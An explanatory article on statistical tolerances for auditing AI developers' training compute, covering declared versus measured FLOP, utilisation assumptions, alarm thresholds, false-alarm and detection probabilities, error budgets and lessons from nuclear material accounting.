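# Setting tolerances for AI training compute audits: missed violations and false alarms

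## What a compute audit compares

A compute audit checks how much computation an artificial intelligence (AI) developer has done, and for what purpose. The developer declares what it used its chips for. An outside auditor independently estimates how much work the chips did and compares that estimate with the declared total. If the estimate is clearly larger, some of the work has no declared purpose and may have been a training run the developer wanted to hide. Such audits mainly interest people who study possible agreements, between states or between a state and its companies, to limit the training of very large models, because those limits would mean little if nobody could check compliance.

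The totals never match exactly, even for an honest developer. Meters drift, chips run slightly faster or slower than the auditor assumed, and staff forget to log runs that crashed. The auditor needs a tolerance, or alarm threshold, which is the largest gap to accept without follow-up. Lowering the tolerance catches more hidden training but also brings more honest developers under suspicion. The right setting depends first on what goes into each total.

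### Measured and declared compute

Both sides of the comparison are measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Every chip has a theoretical peak rate. For an Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip, the peak at 16-bit precision is close to 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. No chip sustains its peak, because it spends part of its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a chip achieves, and it varies between jobs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives a range from below 1% to around 90%.

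Running time is usually counted in chip-hours, which is also how cloud companies bill. One chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. Multiplying the chip-hours by the chip's peak operations per hour and by its utilisation gives an estimate of the operations performed, called the measured compute. An auditor can also estimate it from power draw or logs.

The calculation of declared compute starts with the training recipe, which states the model's size and design and the amount of data it learns from. These details largely determine the number of operations. For the usual kind of language model, a common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers inside the model) per token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Two of the six run the text forward through the model, and the other four work backwards to calculate how each parameter should change. A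 model with 500 billion parameters that trains on 15.3 trillion tokens therefore needs about 4.6 × 10²⁵ operations. The developer adds the compute for any other uses, such as experiments or answering customers' queries, and the total is its declared compute. Unexplained compute is measured compute minus declared compute for one audit period.

Hidden training shows up in the difference between measured and declared compute because training uses chip time and electricity whether or not anyone declares it. Suppose a developer declares the long first phase, in which a model learns to predict text, but not a later phase of reinforcement learning. In that later phase, the model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the training process adjusts the parameters to favour whatever scored well. This work raises the measured total but not the declared total. The developer could try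 to fill the gap by padding the declared recipe with tokens the model never saw, so an auditor also has to check that the declared work took place.

### Operations the model needs and operations the chip executes

There are two correct ways to count the operations in a training run. Model operations are those the training recipe requires, each counted once. Hardware operations are all those the chip executes, including repeats. Operations are repeated because the backward pass needs intermediate values from the forward pass, and storing them all uses a lot of scarce memory, so engineers often discard some and recompute them when needed.

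*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of an operator that declares a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP when its chips actually performed 1.5 × 10²⁵, because of heavy recomputation. A third of the operations the chips performed are therefore missing from the declaration. An auditor who treated this gap as a violation would accuse an honest operator, but one who accepted it as normal recomputation would let a dishonest operator use 5 × 10²⁴ operations for undeclared work. The factor of 1.5 is somewhat high. By the rule of thumb above, repeating the whole forward pass once adds two operations to every six, an increase of a third rather than a half. Even that gap is far too large to cover with a general allowance for error.

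The same distinction applies to utilisation. Model utilisation counts only the operations the recipe requires, while hardware utilisation also counts repeated operations. Both totals in an audit have to follow the same convention, or they can't be meaningfully compared.

### A worked example

Take a developer that runs 48,000 chips for 30 days. Each has a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and the auditor puts utilisation at 40%. Thirty days are 2,592,000 seconds, so the measured compute is

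48,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 2,592,000 ≈ 5.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The developer declares only the recipe with 500 billion parameters and 15.3 trillion tokens. For simplicity, this example assumes no recomputation, so the model and hardware operation counts are equal. The recipe accounts for 4.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which leaves 4 × 10²⁴ unexplained. That is 8% of the total, or about as many operations as 3,900 of the chips would perform if they ran other work all month.

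Whether 8% is alarming depends on how far an honest developer's gap tends to be from zero, which is usually measured by the standard deviation of that developer's unexplained compute, written σ (sigma). This example assumes that σ is 5% of the measured total, or 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and that it combines a random error of 4% with a systematic error of 3%. Random error varies independently from audit to audit, so it partly cancels when audits are added together. Systematic error persists from one audit to the next and does not cancel, as when the auditor misjudges the same chip's efficiency in the same direction every month. The two errors are treated as independent, so they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, and √(4² + 3²) = 5. These percentages are illustrative, and no one has measured them at a real site. On these figures the gap is 1.6 times σ, which is larger than most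 honest errors but not large enough to be conclusive.

### Three ways to do the accounting

The example assumed 40% utilisation, but estimating that number is most of the difficulty in a real audit. An auditor has no simple way to measure from outside the chip how fast it is computing. Baker and colleagues describe three ways around this problem, all using sensors outside the chip, and each requires the auditor to estimate something different.

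Their option A counts chip-hours and assumes that the declared work ran efficiently. Electricity meters on the units that feed each server show how long the chips were active, with cameras and tamper-evident packaging as a guard against interference. The auditor then credits the developer with the time that its declared work should have taken:

chip-hours accounted for = declared model operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed model utilisation).

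In the worked example, the site logs 34.56 million chip-hours. At 40% utilisation the recipe accounts for 31.94 million, leaving 2.62 million, the same gap as before apart from rounding. The auditor is taking the 40% on trust. If the developer's engineers have reached 50% without disclosing it, the declared run needed only 25.56 million chip-hours and 9 million were free for other work, but the auditor still calculates a remainder of 2.62 million.

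Baker and colleagues suggest that the auditor guard against this by estimating utilisation on the high side. But if the auditor assumes 50% for a developer whose chips actually run at 40%, the audit will find nine million unexplained chip-hours, 26% of the total, most of them produced by the assumption. They therefore propose using the best utilisation that developers achieve in practice (they report that around 50% is common in training) rather than a large overestimate, and helping a less efficient developer reach it if necessary. They acknowledge that such help between rival states amounts to technology transfer.

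Option B works in operations instead of hours. The auditor records power draw over time, multiplies it by an estimate of how many operations the chip performs per unit of energy, and gets a total of hardware operations. The credit for declared work is then

hardware operations accounted for = declared model operations × (hardware utilisation ÷ model utilisation).

The ratio in brackets is the allowance for recomputation. In Scher and Thiergart's example, a ratio of 1.5 closes the gap, while with the most cautious ratio, 1, the honest operator cannot account for a third of its work. A protocol could forbid recomputation beyond some ratio, but this would make training much less efficient. For inference (running a finished model), the two kinds of utilisation are normally the same, so the problem mostly goes away.

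Under option B, the auditor also takes on trust the conversion from energy to operations, which varies with the number format, clock speed, cooling and workload. Using Nvidia's A100 chips, Kimpson, Baker and Graham found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) that power readings alone constrain the total only weakly, and that re-running the declared work narrows the range. Baker and colleagues suggest that measurements may show only that a server did either a certain amount of one workload or a certain amount of another. Suppose one server could have done 100 units of job X or 200 of job Y, and a second could have done 200 of X or 100 of Y. The developer could claim 100 of X on the first and 100 of Y on the second, but actually do 200 of Y on the first and 200 of X on the second, hiding 100 units of each job. The auditor can counter this by rejecting combinations of claims that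 so plainly waste capacity.

With option C, the auditor checks whether each chip-hour's pattern of power draw or data traffic over time looks like the declared work, instead of converting anything into operations. Only chip-hours with the expected signature count as explained. The auditor trusts that no other workload can produce the same signature and that the reference signature is genuine. Scher and Thiergart doubt the first assumption when the auditor has only high-level readings, since a state could probably accept training 20% less efficiently to make it look like inference. They suggest that inspectors get temporary access to the code while recording a baseline.

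In an early-stage experiment, Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, fitted a model to a baseline recording of the electric current during permitted work, then used it to detect training hidden among inference. It caught all 188 hidden episodes, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but at that rate a single monitor would raise about 80 false alarms in a 30-day audit. The experiment also showed that if the operator trains during the baseline recording, the monitor can miss later training without any sign that something is wrong.

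Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the regular beat that appears in a facility's power draw when thousands of chips train in step. On simulated power data with no attempt to hide the training, they detected at least 96% of training runs while wrongly flagging 1% of innocent cases. Of eight disguises, only extreme variation in the work per step defeated the method, hiding training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. Over a whole day, they still caught at least 87% of these runs. The results are encouraging for telling training from inference, but they do not yet provide a reconciled total for a real data centre.

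Options A and B cannot be combined for training, because the cautious assumption under A is that model utilisation is as high as possible, while under B it is that there is no recomputation. Option C can be used with either. It could also expose an unexpectedly efficient developer whom Option A would miss, because a change of method may alter the signature.

All three also depend on checks outside the accounting itself. Someone has to confirm that the declared work took place, for instance by re-running parts of it in a data centre that both sides trust. Someone also has to look for secret sites, since the accounting covers only known ones. Given those checks, a developer is cleared, in Scher and Thiergart's version, if too few unverified operations or chip-hours remain for a violation. The gap need not be zero, and not every chip has to be included in the sum. If inspectors confirm that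 a group of 128 chips, for example, has too little bandwidth to the outside to join a large training run, its exact operation count matters much less.

The nearest established practice is nuclear material accounting, in which inspectors compare the uranium or plutonium in an operator's books with what they can measure on site. Compute auditors likewise compare two totals and judge how much of the difference is error. But a nuclear inspector who doubts a figure for plutonium can usually weigh the container again, whereas a chip-hour leaves only records. Nuclear inspectors also have both totals in units of mass, while compute auditors need an estimate like the 40% above to convert chip-hours and joules into operations.

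### Whether anyone does this yet

As of early December 2026, no government, treaty body or outside auditor is publicly known to have reconciled compute totals in this way, though intelligence agencies or companies may do so in private. The lack of public examples is consistent with what Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025, that many of the technologies had yet to be built or stress-tested. Scher and Thiergart had been more hopeful about compute accounting in 2024, rating it moderately feasible with less than a year of development.

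Later assessments are no more favorable. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, a survey of 1 December by a self-described non-expert, judges that the technical tools "aren't ready to deploy today". In an interview with Shapira, *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the consultancy Gladstone AI, takes the same view of verifying a Chinese halt to AI development. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want the United States to speed up work on verification, which suggests that working systems do not yet exist.

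There is also no agreement in force that would use such an audit. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* treats compute as something outsiders can detect and quantify, and says that self-reporting does not replace external verification. But it describes an international system of compute reporting as an idea under discussion. According to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the American and Chinese governments had refused to slow AI through regulation as of November 2026.

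Existing and planned rules cover quantities close to those a compute audit compares. A US Commerce Department export rule released on 16 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips bound for data centres that give companies from China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing capacity. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "aggregate TPP", a measure of processing performance, and The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that at about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. The threshold applies to the capacity available to a customer, not to the operations the chips perform. Malaysia may come closer to collecting what an auditor would need. The Vanguard USA reports that the country's trade minister said in November that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports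 and power use. An auditor could use those figures for the measured side of an audit, but would still need a declared recipe to compare them with.

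## The alarm threshold and the two kinds of error

An honest developer's gap may exceed whatever tolerance the auditor chooses, which is a false alarm, or a developer may hide compute and still stay below it, which is a miss. The auditor can calculate how often each will happen from the tolerance, σ and the amount hidden, if they assume a distribution for honest errors.

### A one-sided test

An honest developer's unexplained compute is usually assumed to follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. It then falls within one σ of zero about two-thirds of the time, and more than 2σ above zero only about one time in 44. If a developer hides an amount M of compute, the whole curve shifts, and the unexplained compute varies around M instead of zero, with roughly the same σ.

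Nuclear inspectors apply the same reasoning to "material unaccounted for", which is what entered a plant minus what left it and minus any growth in the stock. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* explains that measurement error keeps this balance away from zero even when nothing is missing. An inspector therefore looks for a shift in the mean of a bell curve, and σ limits every method of finding one. A nuclear inspector worries about finding less material than the books show, while a compute auditor worries about finding more work than the developer declared. The bell curve is also easier to defend in the nuclear case. Sandia argues that even biases behave like random errors over a long enough period, but a compute auditor with only a few months of data can't count on that.

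The auditor raises an alarm only for large positive gaps because covert work can only add energy, as Kimpson and colleagues explain in their study of A100 power draw. A large negative gap may still point to a broken meter or a padded declaration, but it calls for a separate check. If the auditor split a 5% false alarm probability equally between the two ends of the curve, the upper threshold would rise from 1.645σ to 1.96σ, and hiding compute would become easier.

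### The formulas

Call the threshold T and the false alarm probability a. An honest gap exceeds T with probability

a = 1 − Φ(T/σ),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that lies below x. Turning this around gives the threshold for any chosen a:

T = z(1−a) × σ.

Here z(1−a) is the point on the standard normal curve with a share 1−a of the area to its left. It is 1.645 for a = 5% and 3.09 for a = 0.1%.

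When the developer hides M, the gap exceeds T if the measurement error alone exceeds T − M. The probability of that is 1 − Φ((T − M)/σ). Because the curve is symmetrical, this equals Φ((M − T)/σ), and substituting the formula for T gives

detection probability = Φ(M/σ − z(1−a)).

If the auditor demands a detection probability d, the smallest reliably detectable amount is the M at which the formula gives exactly d:

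smallest reliably detectable amount = (z(1−a) + z(d)) × σ.

### The threshold is smaller than the amount an auditor can reliably catch

In the running example, σ is 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With a 5% false alarm probability, the threshold is 1.645σ, or 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The observed gap of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP is just below the threshold, so it raises no alarm.

A developer who hides exactly 4.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP has an even chance of escaping detection, because measurement error is as likely to push the gap below the threshold as above it. The auditor has a 95% chance of catching a developer only if the hidden amount is at least 1.645σ larger, or 3.29σ in all. That is 8.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is 16% of the measured total and about what 7,900 of the 48,000 chips would do in a month. An agency that reports its tolerance as the amount it can reliably detect is therefore giving half the true figure.

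The table gives the detection probability for several hidden amounts, at a loose and a strict threshold.

| Hidden compute | FLOP | Caught at 5% false alarms | Caught at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 1σ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 26% | 2% |
| 1.645σ | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 50% | 7% |
| 3.09σ | 7.7 × 10²⁴ | 93% | 50% |
| 3.29σ | 8.2 × 10²⁴ | 95% | 58% |
| 4.74σ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 99.9% | 95% |

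A developer whose gap is below the threshold may still be hiding compute. If the auditor observes a gap of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, they can be 95% confident only that the hidden amount is below (4.0 + 4.1) × 10²⁴ = 8.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

These probabilities come from a bell curve that describes honest error, so they also assume that the developer does not manipulate the measurement. Kimpson and colleagues distinguish meter noise, which averages out over time, from quantities the operator controls. On their A100, a 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules, depending mostly on the numbers being multiplied. If a developer's choices lower the measured total by 3%, or 0.6σ, the chance of catching 8.2 × 10²⁴ hidden operations falls from 95% to 85%.

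The auditor can also work in the opposite direction, starting from the amount that must not go undetected. *Setting NRC Alarm Thresholds Inventory Differences and Process Unit Loss* (1995) describes how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission bases its thresholds on a goal quantity for each site, a required detection probability and the standard error. In the notation used here, that corresponds to

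T = goal quantity − z(d) × σ.

The false alarm probability then follows from the other choices. With a goal of 10²⁵ FLOP (4σ) and 95% detection, the threshold is 2.355σ and about 0.9% of honest audits raise an alarm. With a goal of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP (2σ) and the same detection probability, the threshold drops to 0.355σ and 36% of honest audits raise one. Later sections discuss how to choose the goal and the probabilities.

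### How many alarms are false

A 5% false alarm probability means that 5% of audits of honest developers raise an alarm. The share of alarms that are false can be different, because it also depends on how many developers are cheating, which the auditor doesn't know.

Suppose an agency carries out 1,200 audits a year, say one a month at each of 100 sites, and that in 1% of them the developer is hiding 3.29σ. That makes 1,188 honest audits and 12 violations. At a 5% false alarm probability, the agency can expect about 59 false alarms and 11 true ones. An investigator who picks an alarm at random has roughly five chances in six of investigating an honest developer, even though the test catches 95% of violations of this size. In general, if p is the share of audits with a violation and d is the chance of catching it,

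share of alarms that are false = a(1 − p) ÷ [a(1 − p) + dp].

If the agency lowers the false alarm probability to 0.1%, it can expect about one false alarm and seven true ones. Most alarms are now real, but the agency misses about five of the 12 violations, compared with fewer than one before.

The same problem affects tests that perform very well in the laboratory. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, trained a classifier to recognise AI training from a chip's readings, such as its power draw, temperature and utilisation. It identified 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. Training made up 97.4% of what it flagged, but more than half the runs in their collection were training runs. If only 1% of the runs were training, about three-quarters of the flags would be false at the same error rates.

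Rahman and Tajdari also point out that different users would want different thresholds. A regulator looking for covert training would probably accept more false positives to avoid missing a case, while a cloud company would rather not flag legitimate customers.

The size of the gap contains more information than the alarm alone. Sandia National Laboratories suggest, as an illustration, dividing the height of one bell curve by the height of the other at the observed value. A gap of 1.6σ, as in the running example, is slightly more likely from an honest developer than from one hiding 3.29σ, by a ratio of about 1.2 to 1. At 1.7σ, just above the 5% threshold, the ratio is about 1.2 to 1 the other way, so the alarm should barely change the auditor's mind. A gap of 4σ is about 2,300 times more likely under the violation. Even if only one audit in 100 involves such a violation, the odds are then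 about 23 to 1 that this developer is hiding something. The auditor should therefore report the size of the gap as well as whether it crossed the threshold. Ratios this high, however, depend on the bell curve being accurate far from its centre.

### Setting the threshold from honest records

All of this assumes that σ is known. In practice, an auditor would have to estimate it, ideally from past audits of developers known to be honest.

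The auditor could also set the threshold directly from those records, without assuming a bell curve, by choosing the value that only 5% of honest gaps exceed. Kimpson and colleagues did this in their simulations of data-centre power, where no formula described how the detector's score is distributed when there is no large training run to detect. They generated many power traces without such a run and set the threshold at the score that 1% of them exceeded. They note that a real auditor would need either recordings known to be free of training or artificial traces built from each observed one.

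This works for power traces, which last a few minutes each. A monthly compute audit produces 12 records a year. To estimate the threshold that only one honest audit in 1,000 exceeds, the auditor needs records from at least 1,000 honest audits, which would take 83 years at a single site. Compute auditors will have to pool records from many sites or fall back on the formula and an estimated σ.

The estimate of σ can easily come out too low. Repeated audits at one site all share the same systematic error, so the spread of their results reflects only the random part, which is 4% in the running example rather than the full 5%. An auditor who used that spread as σ would set the threshold a fifth too low. Averaged over sites, a nominal false alarm probability of 5% would actually be about 9%, and a nominal 0.1% would be about 0.7%. The probability rises by a larger factor for the stricter threshold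 because that threshold lies further out in the tail, where the curve falls faster in proportion to its height.

### A test on a single chip

Kimpson's supply-current experiment of November 2026 is the best available test of a threshold set this way. It checked signatures instead of adding up operations, but choosing a threshold raises the same issues.

Kimpson clamped a current sensor around the auxiliary power cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. The workloads used a small language model with 168 million parameters. The declared activities were reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. He cut the recordings into five-second windows and fitted a second model only to windows of declared activity, with no examples of training. This model scores how unusual a new window is compared with those.

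He then used separate recordings of text generation and idling from a different day, and set the threshold at the score that 5% of their windows exceeded. To avoid false alarms from isolated high scores, the monitor raised an alarm only when three out of five consecutive windows, starting one second apart, exceeded the threshold.

The test day included 192 episodes, each five seconds to four minutes long, in which training alternated with declared inference. The recording cut four of them short. The monitor was in alarm during each of the other 188 or within five seconds after it ended. For 47 episodes, an alarm was already on when the training began. Kimpson counted these as detections because the monitor flagged few of the gaps between episodes in those recordings.

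The monitor caught all 188 episodes at every threshold Kimpson tried, from a nominal false alarm share of 1% to 10%, and never raised more than four alarms on declared work. But the scores for declared and undeclared work overlapped slightly, ranging from 0.39 to 0.68 for declared windows and from 0.66 to 0.71 for undeclared work. Kimpson also fixed the disguises in advance, whereas a real operator could adjust them to the detector.

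The false alarm rate on the test day was lower than the one he had set. Although 5% of the calibration windows exceeded the threshold, only 0.6% of text generation windows and 0.1% of idle windows did so on the test day. The idle chip had scored unusually high on the calibration day, which raised the threshold. If it had scored unusually low that day, there would have been more false alarms than planned.

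Honest behaviour also drifts from day to day. In a rougher check, Kimpson built references from a few minutes of text generation on a single day. On average, these references flagged 11% of the rest of the same recording and 29% of text generation recorded on other days. An auditor should therefore collect honest records over several sessions, and a compute auditor would want months of records covering different models, seasons and software versions.

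### When the calibration data are bad

A threshold set from honest records is only as good as the records. If they are wrong, the consequences may be obvious or invisible.

Kimpson left idling out of the monitor's calibration, which produced false alarms that would be obvious to any auditor. The monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle.

He produced the invisible kind by fitting the model to text generation alone and then including idling in the recordings that set the threshold. Idling scored high because the model had not been fitted to it, and this pushed the threshold above the scores of hidden training as well. The monitor missed all 188 episodes. It also raised no alarms on declared work, so from the outside it looked slightly better than the version that worked. Careless record-keeping could cause this by accident, and an operator can raise the threshold in the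 same way by training during the baseline recording.

A compute audit has the same weakness. Suppose the auditor tries to remove systematic error by measuring a site's average gap over a year and subtracting it from later results. If the developer was hiding 8.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP every month that year, the auditor subtracts that too. When the hiding continues the next year, the corrected gap varies around zero and triggers an alarm in about 5% of audits, the same rate as for an honest developer.

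One defence is a positive control, which is a test on a case the monitor ought to flag. In Kimpson's experiment, a single control run would have exposed the monitor that had failed silently, because it flagged 0.17% of windows of ordinary, undisguised training, while the working monitor flagged 100%.

A passed control is weaker evidence than a failed one, because a monitor can detect undisguised training and still miss training mixed with permitted work. Kimpson recommends controls that resemble declared work as closely as real hidden work would. In a compute audit, this would mean arranging an undeclared run of known size, close to the smallest reliably detectable amount, and checking that the gap rises as expected. This would immediately expose a disconnected meter, and repeated controls would expose an inflated σ because they would rarely cross the threshold. But the control would not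 reveal a developer who had been hiding a steady amount of compute since before calibration, because the known run would add to that amount and the gap would still rise as expected.

The auditor has to make sure the developer was honest when the calibration records were made. Kimpson says inspectors need recordings from periods when the operator cannot train, and compares the problem to checking nuclear warheads against a template, where the difficulty is showing that the template is authentic. A compute auditor could re-run more of the declared work during calibration months than in ordinary ones, but this would confirm only what the developer declared. Ruling out undeclared work would require restricted access to the chips or inspectors on site.

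### From one chip to 48,000

Kimpson's monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. If the auditor installed a monitor on each of the 48,000 chips in the running example, the same rate would produce about 5,500 alarms an hour, too many for any inspectorate to follow up individually.

That figure comes from a single alarm on a single chip. If alarms occur independently, a count of one is statistically compatible with a site-wide rate of about 140 to 30,000 an hour. The evidence for busy chips is weaker still. The alarm came during 8.35 hours of idling, and the test covered less than half an hour of text generation. Kimpson calculates that the absence of alarms during text generation is compatible with a rate of up to 6.3 an hour on each chip. The test day included no prompt reading.

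For the site's 48,000 chips to average one false alarm a day in total, each chip could raise one only about every 131 years. Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence would take around 144,000 chip-days of declared work without an alarm, or three days of such work on all the chips.

However, an auditor could ignore scattered alarms and respond only when several hundred chips were in alarm together. Hiding 8.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would occupy about 7,900 chips for the month, while false alarms are brief. On Kimpson's figures, an idle chip spends at most about 0.1% of its time in alarm, so no more than about 48 of the 48,000 chips would be in false alarm at any moment.

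This rule's weak point is its assumption that false alarms on different chips are independent. A software update or a change in customer demand could make thousands of chips behave in unfamiliar ways at the same time. The site-wide threshold would therefore need its own calibration on honest records from many chips. Kimpson's experiment could not supply these records because it used only one chip.

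## Sources of error in the measured gap

The running example assumed σ was 5% of the measured total. At a real site the auditor would have to estimate σ, since both the false alarm probability and the smallest reliably detectable amount depend on it. One way is to list every step of the calculation, estimate the error each step adds, and combine those errors. Another is to measure how much many past results differed from independent measurements of the same thing. Compute auditors have no public record of past results, so they would have to start with the first method.

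### An error budget for one audit

The measured total is chip-hours times peak rate times utilisation, so a percentage error in any of the three produces the same percentage error in the total. Chip-hours are probably the easiest to get right. A running chip leaves several physical traces, such as its power draw, and Baker and colleagues expect many methods of counting to work. The peak rate normally comes from the manufacturer, which could be colluding with the developer, so Baker and colleagues suggest comparing the chips with known reference chips or scanning their internal layers.

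Utilisation is much harder to estimate. When Meta trained its Llama 3 language model, throughput varied by 1–2% with the time of day, but a month of audit data would average that out. The auditor's uncertainty about how well the developer has tuned its software is more serious. If the true utilisation is 42% and the auditor assumes 40%, the measured total is about 5% too low.

The declared total has errors too. If both totals count hardware operations, the auditor has to multiply the recipe count by an allowance for recomputation. Using a ratio of 1.33 when the true ratio is 1.28 makes the declared total 4% too high. The recipe count can also be slightly wrong, because the rule of six operations per parameter per token leaves out the work of relating each token to the others in the same passage, which grows with the passage's length. Baker and colleagues suggest calculating the count from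 the declared model, data and code, or re-running parts of the program with software that counts operations.

The table shows how such errors might produce the 5% in the running example. All figures are invented and are percentages of the measured total.

| Source of error | Random | Systematic |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours and peak rate | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Utilisation | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| Allowance for recomputation | 1.4% | 1.5% |
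| Recipe and other declared uses | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Combined | 4.0% | 3.0% |

Independent errors often have opposite signs and partly cancel, so each column's total is the square root of the sum of its squared entries (quadrature), as in the original example. For the random column, that is √(1.0² + 3.0² + 1.4² + 2.0²) ≈ 4.0.

Because the errors are squared when they are combined, the largest error gets most of the weight. If the auditor bought better meters and halved both errors in the top row, σ would fall only from 5.0% to 4.9%. Halving both utilisation errors would lower it to 3.7%. An inspectorate with a limited budget should therefore spend it on understanding utilisation before buying more precise meters.

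### Errors that share a cause

Quadrature is only correct for independent errors. Bonner, Burr and colleagues (2017), in *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards*, give the general rule, which has an extra term for every pair of errors that tend to move together. For the gap between two totals it becomes

σ² = (error in measured total)² + (error in declared total)² − 2ρ × (error in measured total) × (error in declared total).

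Here ρ is the correlation between the two errors. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always move together.

Errors can also be correlated within one total. Suppose a site has ten equal groups of chips doing different jobs, and the auditor's utilisation estimate for each group has an error of 4%. If the ten errors are independent, the error in the site's total is 4% ÷ √10, or 1.3%. But if the auditor took all ten estimates from the same faulty benchmark, they are all wrong in the same direction and the total is off by the full 4%.

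If 48,000 chips each had their own power meter with an independent error of 5%, the error in the total would be about 0.02%, but it would be 5% if the manufacturer had miscalibrated every meter by that same amount. In a large data centre, almost all the error that matters is therefore shared by many chips.

Bonner and colleagues describe each nuclear measurement as the true value plus two errors, one that changes from item to item and another that stays the same throughout an inspection but changes before the next. A compute audit would have errors of the second kind, which could account for the 4% random error in the running example. An unusual mix of jobs in March might make the estimate too high for every chip on the site, and April's mix might make it too low. Such an error does not cancel out across chips, but it counts as random here because it varies independently from audit to audit.

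A shared assumption can also make the gap misleadingly small. Suppose the auditor has no independent estimate of utilisation and derives one from the declaration. The declared 4.6 × 10²⁵ operations are 37% of what the chips could have done at their peak, so the auditor assumes 37%. The measured total then equals the declared total exactly, whatever the developer did. The two errors cancel in the formula and σ is zero, even though the auditor has not tested the declaration.

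### Published error sizes

Researchers have measured some entries in the budget on real chips, but none in an audit of a working data centre. Kimpson and colleagues found that the energy used per operation by A100s of the same model agreed to within 2–3%. They expect larger differences between chip generations, firmware versions and cooling systems. They found no published accuracy figure for the A100's built-in energy counter, so they adopted a tolerance of ±5% from Nvidia's documentation for much older chips.

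A meter outside the chip has its own errors, which depend on where it sits. According to Baker and colleagues, a few standard electricity meters might be enough to record the power of a whole data centre, but the auditor then has to estimate and subtract what the cooling, networking equipment and ordinary processors used. Metering each AI chip separately avoids the subtraction but may require changes to the server design and thousands of extra devices.

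Converting power into operations adds more error than measuring the power. In a test on two V100s, an Nvidia chip several generations old, the experimenter ran 88 variants of a small language-model training job ten times each, fitted an estimator to two-thirds of the variants and tried it on the rest. The best version of the estimator had a median error of 10.4%. Adding readings of memory and interconnect activity to a simple estimator that used power alone raised its median error from 12.9% to 15.1%.

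If those errors follow a bell curve, a median error of 10.4% corresponds to a σ of about 15%, three times the figure in the running example. The smallest reliably detectable amount would then be about half of the measured total. Part of this error may be systematic, because a month-long training run is a single variant, and any error the estimator makes on that variant may persist all month.

The same experimenter then wrote training jobs meant to mislead the estimator. The median error rose to about 25%, and the worst estimate was 41% too low. Error measured in cooperative tests is therefore a poor guide to how the method would perform against a developer trying to beat it.

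### How well anyone can know σ

Nuclear inspectors have found that budgets like the one above tend to underestimate error. Bonner and colleagues use the term "dark uncertainty" for error that shows up in practice but is missing from the budget. One method infers a container's uranium enrichment from the gamma rays it emits. Its random error can be below 0.5% under good conditions, but measurements on drums of uranium oxide showed more random error than the budget predicted. Inspectors often have to bring the detector to the plant, where conditions vary and a drum's contents may be uneven or unlike the calibration material. A compute auditor who calibrates on a test cluster and then visits a data centre with different cooling and software should also expect more error than the budget predicts.

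Nuclear inspectors measure some of the same items as the plant's operator and study the differences to find the error that the budget omits. This gives only a rough estimate of σ. In simulations with five inspections of ten items each, Bonner and colleagues found that the estimate of the random error was typically off by 8% to 37% of its value, depending on the shape of the error distribution. The estimate of the systematic error was off by about 50%, because five inspections give only five examples of it.

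A 50% error in the estimate of the systematic part would matter in a compute audit. If the true systematic error in the running example were 4.5% rather than 3%, σ would be 6.0%, and a threshold intended to give 5% false alarms would give about 9%. If it were 1.5%, the false alarm probability would be below 3%, and the auditor would miss violations that a tighter threshold would catch.

Compute auditors could copy the method by comparing their own estimates with the developer's internal logs. But the usual calculation assumes that the operator has not falsified the data, so it measures error and cannot show that the operator was honest.

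### Honest developers who use their chips badly

Better statistics cannot remove the dilemma over assumed utilisation described earlier. If auditors assume low utilisation, an efficient developer has spare chip time, but if they assume high utilisation, an honest but slower developer has chip-hours it cannot explain.

An honest developer's unexplained share of chip-hours is

1 − (actual utilisation ÷ assumed utilisation),

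and the share that an unexpectedly efficient developer could use without creating any gap is

1 − (assumed utilisation ÷ actual utilisation).

The table applies these formulas to two developers, one running at 40% and the other at 50%. It keeps σ at 5% and the threshold at 1.645σ, or 8.2% of chip-hours.

| Assumed utilisation | Unexplained share, honest developer at 40% | Chance that this developer triggers an alarm | Share a developer at 50% could hide |
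|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0% | 5% | 20% |
| 45% | 11% | 72% | 10% |
| 50% | 20% | 99% | 0% |

No value in the table works for both developers. With the compromise of 45%, the audit would still wrongly flag the honest developer in most months, and the other developer could use a tenth of the site undetected. The error is also systematic, so the honest developer would set off alarms month after month, which could easily look like a pattern of cheating.

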